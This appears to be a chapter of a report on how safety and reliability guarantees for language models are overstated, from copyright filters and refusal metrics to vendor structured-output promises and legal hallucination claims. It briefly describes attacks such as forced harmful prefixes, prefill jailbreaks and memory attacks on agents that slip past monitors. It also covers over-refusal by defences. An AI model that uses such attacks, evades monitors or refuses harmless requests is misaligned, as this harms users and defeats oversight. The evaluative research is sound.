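| *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* | "Certified Mitigation" | Detection of long verbatim quotations | The software has indexed the protected works |

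### Blocking exact text

A filter for exact text can offer a guarantee by construction, because software can compare strings without judging their meaning. The system in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of a large collection of strings. To store a string, the software calculates several positions from it and marks them in a long row of bits. To look up a string, it checks whether all of that string's positions are marked. A stored string always passes this check, but one that was never stored occasionally passes too, because other strings have marked the same positions.

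The software stores every run of 25 characters from the protected works and looks up every run of 25 characters in the model's reply. Any copied passage of 25 characters or more produces a match, and overlapping matches are merged into one longer quotation. For example, 16 matches in a row, each starting one character after the last, form a quotation of 25 + 16 − 1 = 40 characters.

The paper's title refers to infringement, which is a legal question, but its text accurately says that the method certifies the extraction of long quotes. If a reply changes every 25th character of a passage, the longest exact run is 24 characters, so a match isn't guaranteed, even though 96% of the characters are the same. A close paraphrase or a translation can also infringe copyright without sharing a long run of characters. And some matches aren't infringement, since a common phrase such as "at the end of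 the day, the" is more than 25 characters long.

A filter that blocks exact text from the training data doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose the data include the sentence "Ana Silva's clinic diagnosed her with epilepsy in 2019." The filter would block that sentence but allow "Ana Silva has had epilepsy since a 2019 diagnosis", which reveals the same secret.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from copying any long sequence of its training data exactly, and then got the model to reveal memorised text in altered form. For some models, they only had to change the style of the prompt, for instance by writing it in capitals. The filter did what they had proved it would, but a developer would have been wrong to say it protected privacy.

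### Counting refusal phrases

Many tests of defences count a reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method is easy to run and repeat, but a model can use one of these phrases and then give the harmful answer, or refuse without using any of them.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, avoided relying on phrases alone. They studied a direction in a model's internal numbers that controls whether it refuses, and gave each reply two separate scores. A refusal score recorded whether the reply contained a typical refusal phrase, and a safety score recorded whether a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the content safe. The two scores distinguish four kinds of reply:

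| | Safe content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase present | A complete refusal | A refusal followed by the harmful answer |
| Refusal phrase absent | Harmless advice, a differently worded refusal, or nonsense | A plain harmful answer |

Suppose that out of 100 replies, 60 are complete refusals, 20 refuse and then cause harm, 10 are safe without a refusal phrase, and 10 are plain harmful answers. Counting refusal phrases gives a safety rate of 80%, but the true rate is 70%. The count misclassifies 30 replies, but the rate is only 10 points too high because the 10 safe replies counted as harmful offset 10 of the 20 harmful replies counted as safe. On another model, the errors might not cancel at all.

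Sample replies from Ji and colleagues show both kinds of error. When a user asked how to make someone doubt their own abilities, a rival method's reply began by calling this a "harmful and dangerous thing to do" and then recommended constant criticism and isolating the person from friends. InferenceGuard's reply told the user that such manipulation is harmful and not to try it. A simple list of phrases would have missed this refusal because it contained neither "I'm sorry" nor "I cannot".

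A safety classifier makes errors too, but they differ from those of a phrase list. A researcher can have people read only the replies on which the two scores disagree, which is much less work than reading them all.

### Leaving out what a defence costs

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the paper also reports how the defence handles harmless requests and how much time and computation it needs.

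SafeDecoding, a 2024 method, pairs a model with an "expert" copy that has had extra safety training. The expert influences the first few tokens of each reply, and the original model writes the rest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares SafeDecoding with two versions of the paper's own method, RGD, on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison uses XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

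| Method | Refused, among prompts it should refuse | Answered, among prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 98.05% | 56.24% |
| RGD | 96.30% | 86.52% |
| RGD-residual | 96.40% | 87.88% |

Of the three methods, SafeDecoding refuses dangerous prompts most often. Given 1,000 prompts of each kind, it would refuse about 18 more of the dangerous ones than RGD, but also about 303 more of the harmless ones. XSTest uses deliberately confusing prompts, so the gap on harmless everyday requests would probably be smaller.

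The comparison may also be unfair to SafeDecoding. Its expert model was built for Llama 3 but guided Llama 3.1, and the researchers were comparing it with their own method. With a better-matched expert, SafeDecoding might refuse fewer harmless prompts.

Over-refusal can make a defence look efficient. In another part of the same comparison, SafeDecoding finished sooner than the undefended model because it refused about 63% of a set of prompts that the model normally answers. Its refusals had a median length of about 30 tokens, against 128 for ordinary replies. When replies are of normal length, running a second model slows generation. *SafeSpec* (2026) reports that SafeDecoding and a similar method reduced generation speed on Qwen3 32B to between 61% and 82% of normal.

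Search methods can be far slower. Ji and colleagues report that the version of InferenceGuard that reached a 91.04% safety rate on Alpaca-7B took 71 seconds per reply, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone. They deserve credit for listing the times beside the safety rates, since a developer of a live chatbot would probably rule out a method this slow.

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots attack success against the amount of computation used. In its test, an attacker forces the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, and the defence searches for a safe continuation. With a budget of about 90 trillion calculations, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against the simplest defence, which writes several complete replies and picks the safest. It succeeded about 70% and 80% of the time against two more elaborate search methods, which spent much of the budget on calls to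 the model that scores safety. A chart of attack rates that left out computation could have ranked the methods in the opposite order.

Small differences in these data need care because the test apparently had only 32 prompts, since all the reported rates are multiples of 1/32. Doubling the number of options that one method explored at each step lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2%, which would be a difference of seven prompts, but raised the computing from 122 to 320 trillion calculations. The continuations were at most 32 tokens long, so the test had little chance of catching harm that appears late.

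How often a defence refuses safe prompts also varies between models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that several cautious defences refused many safe prompts, and that the over-refusal rates of two others varied greatly with the model and the test set. A rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done worse against adaptive ones, which attackers design with the defence in mind.

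### Claims that match the evidence

Some papers state their limits as clearly as their results. *BarrierSteer* (2026) controls a language model's internal numbers with a control barrier function, a tool from robotics that keeps a machine's state inside a region known to be safe. The paper states in an appendix that this does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee.

The method learns its safe region from a limited set of examples, so it can't certify every internal state that a model might reach. A state that the classifier labels safe can still lead to unsafe text, because the model does more processing before it chooses a token. The stated goal is to steer replies towards a learned approximation of the safe region. Part of this claim is mathematical, and part depends on the quality of the classifier.

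*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, and it separates two claims by their strength. For one class of attack, the monitor tests exactly the property that defines a successful attack. A monitor that works as designed therefore rejects these attacks by definition, and the researchers only need to measure how often the program departs from its design. Ji's proof is nearly as circular, because it rules out over-budget replies by giving them an infinite penalty, but *ConfGuard* says where its argument is circular.

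For attacks that falsify sensor readings, the protection depends on an inequality that varies with the machine and the data and, as the paper states, fails on some inputs. The paper also reports that the monitor can cause harm. If false readings pass the check, the monitor enforces the wrong decision that follows from them, even when the agent would have been more cautious without it. The paper names a class of attacks that neither claim covers and measures them separately, although the monitor doesn't help against them.

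*ChannelGuard* (2026), a paper on messages between AI agents, distinguishes attacks that its defence blocked from attacks that the model rejected unaided. Against one attack on the agents' memory, its gate blocked 20 runs with GPT-5, 11 with Qwen and none with Llama. The attack never succeeded on Llama because the model rejected it without the gate's help. A paper that reported only the number of successful attacks could have credited the gate with perfect protection on Llama. *ChannelGuard* also lists among its main findings that paraphrased attacks defeat its gates.

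Even an accurately worded guarantee may be a poor reason to rely on a system. Amer and colleagues distinguish proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying relying on it in a particular application. A hospital, for instance, would need evidence that its patients' questions meet the assumptions and that the remaining errors are acceptable.

The paper that proves certain checkers must make infinitely many errors also states the limits of that result. The proof sets no minimum for the average error, because infinitely many texts can together have a probability of one in a million. It also doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage the attack would do, so a developer still has to measure both.

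## How does vendor documentation overstate its guarantees?

Vendor documentation reaches a much wider audience than research papers do, and developers write code that depends on it. When vendors document structured output, they tend to promise valid output without qualification near the top of a page and list exceptions further down. A developer who reads only the promise may leave out code needed to handle the exceptions.

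### What OpenAI's "always" covers

In the August 2026 version of its developer guide, OpenAI says Structured Outputs ensures the model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". The guide lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit. Later in the guide, OpenAI says a response might not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit.

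OpenAI stated the claim more precisely when it announced the feature in 2024. It wrote that if a response contains no refusal and nothing interrupted it, the model "will reliably produce valid JSON matching the supplied schema". This is close to what the proof for masks establishes. A developer's software can check both conditions because the service puts a refusal in a separate field and reports why the model stopped. The announcement also included an easily missed exception for models that call several functions at once, since those calls might not match their schemas. OpenAI told developers to switch off simultaneous calls.

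The announcement also separated the effect of training from the effect of the mask. On OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas scored 93%, and the same version with constrained decoding scored 100%. The 93% reflects how the trained model behaved on these tests and could be different for other schemas. There is more reason to expect 100% with constrained decoding, since an exact mask works with any model, but the score itself is weak evidence because OpenAI didn't give the number of tests.

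OpenAI also promises in the guide that developers needn't worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value", an enum being a list of allowed values. The model can still choose the wrong value from the list. OpenAI also warns that a model may make things up when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in that case, which works only if the model follows that instruction.

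### Valid "in most cases"

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* (version of 1 December 2026) lists the feature's benefits as "Always valid", "Type safe" and "Reliable". Much further down, Anthropic writes that structured outputs "guarantee schema compliance in most cases" and describes three situations in which they may not.

If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The service still returns the status code for a successful request, and the customer pays for the tokens. A program that checks only the status code would try to read the refusal as a data record. To detect refusals, the program can check for the stop reason "refusal". Replies that reached the token limit, which may contain incomplete JSON, have a different stop reason.

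The remaining exception is that Claude may return a listed value with different capitalization, typically at the start of a word that follows a space. In Anthropic's example, the schema allows "Conversation topic 3" but the output contains "Conversation Topic 3". The response still ends normally, without an error or a special stop reason. A program that sorts support requests by exact label would find no match and might lose the request.

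The decoding engine is under-constrained in this case because it allows text that the schema forbids. With the worst possible model, the only guarantee is that the value matches a listed one apart from capitalization. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only in capitalization. The second recommendation matters because if a list contained both "Plan a" and "Plan A", changing the case of one letter would turn one valid value into the other, and a validator wouldn't detect the error.

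Anthropic went further in its launch post, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), claiming that responses "always match" the developer's schemas and that code "no longer needs failover logic or complex error handling". But a program still needs error handling for refusals, incomplete records and labels that aren't on the list. Anthropic also promised these benefits "without any impact to model performance" but gave no test results. Tests on other models have found anything from small gains in accuracy to large losses, depending partly on the schema.

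People often recommend putting a field for reasoning before the answer. In its current guide, Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning might lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The service also outputs required fields before optional ones, so if the explanation is optional and the answer is required, the answer comes first even when the schema lists it second. The explanation then can't help the model reach the answer.

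### What happens to a minimum of 100

Anthropic's mask doesn't enforce numerical limits. If a developer sends the service a schema with such a limit, it returns an error. Most of the helper functions in Anthropic's software kits avoid the error by rewriting the schema first. Anthropic explains this with a field that has a minimum of 100:

1. The helper removes the minimum, so that the schema it sends asks for any whole number.
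2. It adds the text `{minimum: 100}` to the field's description, which the model reads.
3. The model writes a value, and the mask ensures only that it is a whole number.
4. Some helpers then check the value against the original minimum.

Suppose the field holds the quantity in a wholesale order, and a customer asks for 40 units. If the model writes 40, a helper that validates responses reports an error, which the developer's program has to handle. If the model follows the description and writes 100, every check passes, and the customer gets 60 units too many.

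The developer wrote the type and the minimum in the same schema, but they are now enforced differently. The type holds by construction. The model may still generate a value below the minimum of 100, which a validator can then reject. That guarantee is sound, but it may require retries, whereas Anthropic promises "No retries needed for schema violations" in its list of benefits.

Developers can also easily omit the check. In Python, `messages.parse()` rewrites the schema, sends it and validates the response, while `transform_schema()` only rewrites the schema. If a developer uses `transform_schema()`, sends the result separately and reads the reply with an ordinary JSON parser, nothing checks the minimum.

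The same limit has a different fate at other vendors:

| Service | What happens to a minimum of 100 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported, but returns an error for fine-tuned models |
| Google's Gemini | Supported |
| Amazon Bedrock | Returns an error |
| Anthropic, schema sent directly | Returns an error |
| Anthropic, `messages.parse()` | Moves to the description, with a check afterwards |
| Anthropic, `transform_schema()` | Moves to the description, with no check |

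Rewriting a schema can also empty a field. A developer extracting laboratory results might declare them as a dictionary, because test names vary between patients. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript kits send a dictionary as an object with no permitted keys, so Claude can return only `{}`, whatever the document contains, and the record is valid even though the results are missing. The Java and Ruby kits raise an error instead, so the developer at least learns to use a list of names and values.

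### Google, Amazon and vLLM

The March 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Structured output* guide begins by saying that developers can "guarantee" that output "always adheres to a specific schema" and can use the data "without any post-processing". It then lists the parts of the schema language that Google supports. If a schema includes an unsupported field, the service still handles the request "but ignores the field".

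The list includes date formats but not patterns, so the booking system that needs a date in 2026 would have the same problem here as with XGrammar. The service would accept the schema and drop the rule about the year without reporting an error, even though Google opens by promising that the response will always fit the schema.

Google is more careful in its guide to the Gemini API, another way to access the same family of models. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) had announced that responses "guarantee adherence to a specific schema". But the October 2026 version of the guide, *Structured outputs*, tells developers to "always validate values in your application" and to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are still wrong.

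A company that resells another's model can also leave exceptions out of its documentation. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* promised output that would "conform exactly to a specific JSON schema". The page linked to Anthropic's documentation but didn't repeat the exceptions for refusals, length limits and capitals. It also said that the model "is guaranteed to call the tool" with suitable arguments. The mask can guarantee the form of the arguments if the model calls the tool, but the setting the page describes doesn't make the model call it.

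Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers several companies' models through a service called Bedrock. In *Structured outputs now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS wrote that structured outputs "reduces the need for custom validation logic". By November 2026, AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* made the stronger claim that the feature "Removes the need for custom parsing and validation logic". AWS also promises "strict schema compliance" on that page, but a note adds that a reply that reaches the token limit contains incomplete JSON. The page doesn't mention refusals.

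Bedrock also doesn't enforce default values for fields in a schema. It accepts them, but the model treats them as hints, so AWS warns that "the value is not guaranteed".

AWS's documentation overstates the guarantee for missing information. Developers can allow a field to be null, meaning empty, and AWS tells them that the model "returns null for any field that it cannot fill". But the mask guarantees only that the model can return null, not that it will do so when it should.

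Open-source documentation also overstates its guarantees. vLLM's introduction to guided decoding says the technique "acts as a guarantee that what comes out matches what you expect". A mask can guarantee the format at most, and even that depends on the settings. vLLM's *structured outputs* warns that with Qwen3 Coder models and reasoning switched on, the feature "might become disabled" if the server doesn't separate the reasoning from the answer. To use structured outputs with reasoning, the developer has to add a flag when starting the server.

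| Source | Promise | Exception | Signal to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "always" adheres | Refusal or interrupted reply | Refusal field or stop reason |
| Anthropic | "Always valid" | Refusal or interrupted reply | Stop reason |
| Anthropic | "Always valid" | Capitals in listed values | None |
| Google Cloud | "always adheres" | Unsupported parts of the schema | None |
| AWS | "strict schema compliance" | Reply reaches the token limit | Stop reason |

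### Why vendors allow exceptions

Vendors have good reasons for some of these exceptions. If the schema always took precedence, the format guarantee would be stronger, but the service would be more dangerous, because a schema that requires a list of instructions would leave the model no way to refuse. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that models could still refuse unsafe requests, and Anthropic also puts refusals ahead of the schema.

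Every service also needs a length limit, because a model could otherwise write for ever. Vendors publish the exceptions for cut-off replies and refusals, usually on the same page as the promise, and mark the affected replies so that software can recognise them. For a reply that ends normally and contains no refusal, "always valid" is nearly right. The claim is also useful to customers, since OpenAI's trained model failed 7% of the company's tests without a mask.

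This defence is weaker for wrong capitalisation and ignored rules, because nothing in the response reveals them. A validator would help most in these cases, so telling developers they needn't validate does more harm than the word "always". A program can catch invalid records from any vendor by checking the stop reason and then validating against the original schema. This requires a few lines of code and a plan for the records that fail.

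### When a vendor withdraws a control

A guarantee by construction lasts only as long as the vendor offers the control that provides it. In 2025, Anthropic was promoting prefills as a way to "enforce specific formats like JSON or XML". That claim was too strong even then, because a prefill guaranteed only how a reply began.

Most of Anthropic's current models no longer accept a prefill. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, support ended with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, which return an error if a request ends with one. Anthropic says models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefills are no longer necessary. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept prefills unless the models have been retired, according to the 2 December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

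Few such models are left. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as active, but Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and had announced a week earlier that it would also retire Claude Opus 4.5. Other companies that host Claude set their own retirement dates, and their documentation can lag behind. Google Cloud's page from May 2026 still explained how to prefill a reply, although the three Claude models it listed as available were all version 4.6 or 4.7.

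Anthropic suggests putting instructions in the system prompt, the part of a request that holds the developer's general instructions, and accurately notes that, unlike a prefill, such an instruction "doesn't guarantee how the response starts". In its example, the instruction tells the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, which makes a suitable answer likely. The program then raises an error if the answer isn't A, B or C, and this check guarantees that it accepts nothing else.

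Developers could once require Claude to call a tool instead of replying in text. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects this setting, and Anthropic tells developers to say in the prompt when to use the tool. Token masking can still guarantee the form of a call's arguments, but whether the model makes the call now depends on how it responds to the prompt. One benefit is that the model can skip the call when it isn't appropriate.

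The developer who forces replies to open with "I cannot help with that." needs another way to do this on the newer models. The simplest is to have the software print the sentence and show the model's text after it. This still guarantees the opening, but the model no longer continues from the refusal, so the sentence can no longer influence the rest of the reply.

The developer could instead use a schema with two required fields, the first of which can contain only the refusal sentence. The model would then write the second field after the refusal, much as it did with a prefill. However, Anthropic's exception for capitalization also covers fields with a single permitted value, so the reply might begin "I Cannot help with that." The schema still wouldn't prevent harmful text in the second field.

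Withdrawing prefills also has a safety benefit that Anthropic doesn't mention in its explanation. Attackers can use a prefill to make a reply begin by agreeing to help, as in Kwon's experiments. Removing prefills takes this method away from them, although developers lose the control too.

### Promises that the content is right

Vendors can support a promise about format with a token mask, which blocks tokens that would break the format. Some vendors also promise accurate content, which they need to support with either test results or a definition of accuracy narrow enough for software to enforce.

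Legal publishers have sold research tools that look up cases and statutes and use a language model to write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters with just over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

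Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%. Looking up sources therefore reduced hallucinations considerably but did not come close to eliminating them. With about 200 questions, the 17% figure has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The researchers chose some questions for their difficulty, so everyday use might produce fewer errors. The companies have also changed their products since the tests in 2024.

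One of the errors shows how an advertised claim can be literally true but misleading. When asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, and a link to it works. Ordinary software can guarantee that every link in an answer leads to a real document, just as a mask can guarantee that a field contains a number, but neither can guarantee that the answer is right. A lawyer would probably take "hallucination-free" to mean that it is.

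Amazon offers something closer to a proof. Its Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, and in August 2025 Amazon advertised them as delivering "up to 99% verification accuracy". The method combines language models with formal logic:

1. A language model converts a document, such as a policy on parental leave, into variables and logical rules, which a person can review and correct.
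2. When a customer asks a question, language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables.
3. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, determines whether the translated answer agrees with the rules, contradicts them or needs further information.

Only the third step is logical deduction. Given the rules and the translation, the solver's result is a proof, whichever model wrote the answer. The other two steps depend on how well a model translates. Suppose the policy grants leave after more than 12 months of work, and the chatbot tells an employee with exactly 12 months that they qualify. If the model translates "more than 12" as "at least 12", or records the employee's time as 13 months, the solver will prove that the employee qualifies, even though the policy says otherwise.

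Amazon reduces this risk by producing several translations and comparing them. Disagreement reveals an ambiguous sentence, but the comparison misses any mistake that all the translations share. The advertised accuracy of "up to 99%" reflects the remaining uncertainty, since a purely logical check would need no accuracy rate. "Up to" also means that 99% is the best result, which not every customer can expect. Even at that rate, 100 of every 10,000 verdicts would be wrong, and the figure doesn't show how many of those would approve a false answer. A correct verdict shows only that the answer agrees with the document, which may be out of date.

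Accuracy claims can also have legal consequences. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024 without establishing the true rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

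Pieces's claim that its severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000 would have been hard to support. To show this with 95% confidence, a company needs about 300,000 independently sampled summaries in which competent reviewers find no severe error. The figure also leaves out every error that the company classes as minor. If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

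The US Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, because the developers had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing. Workado had applied a result from one kind of text to another. The commission's final order bars the company from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.
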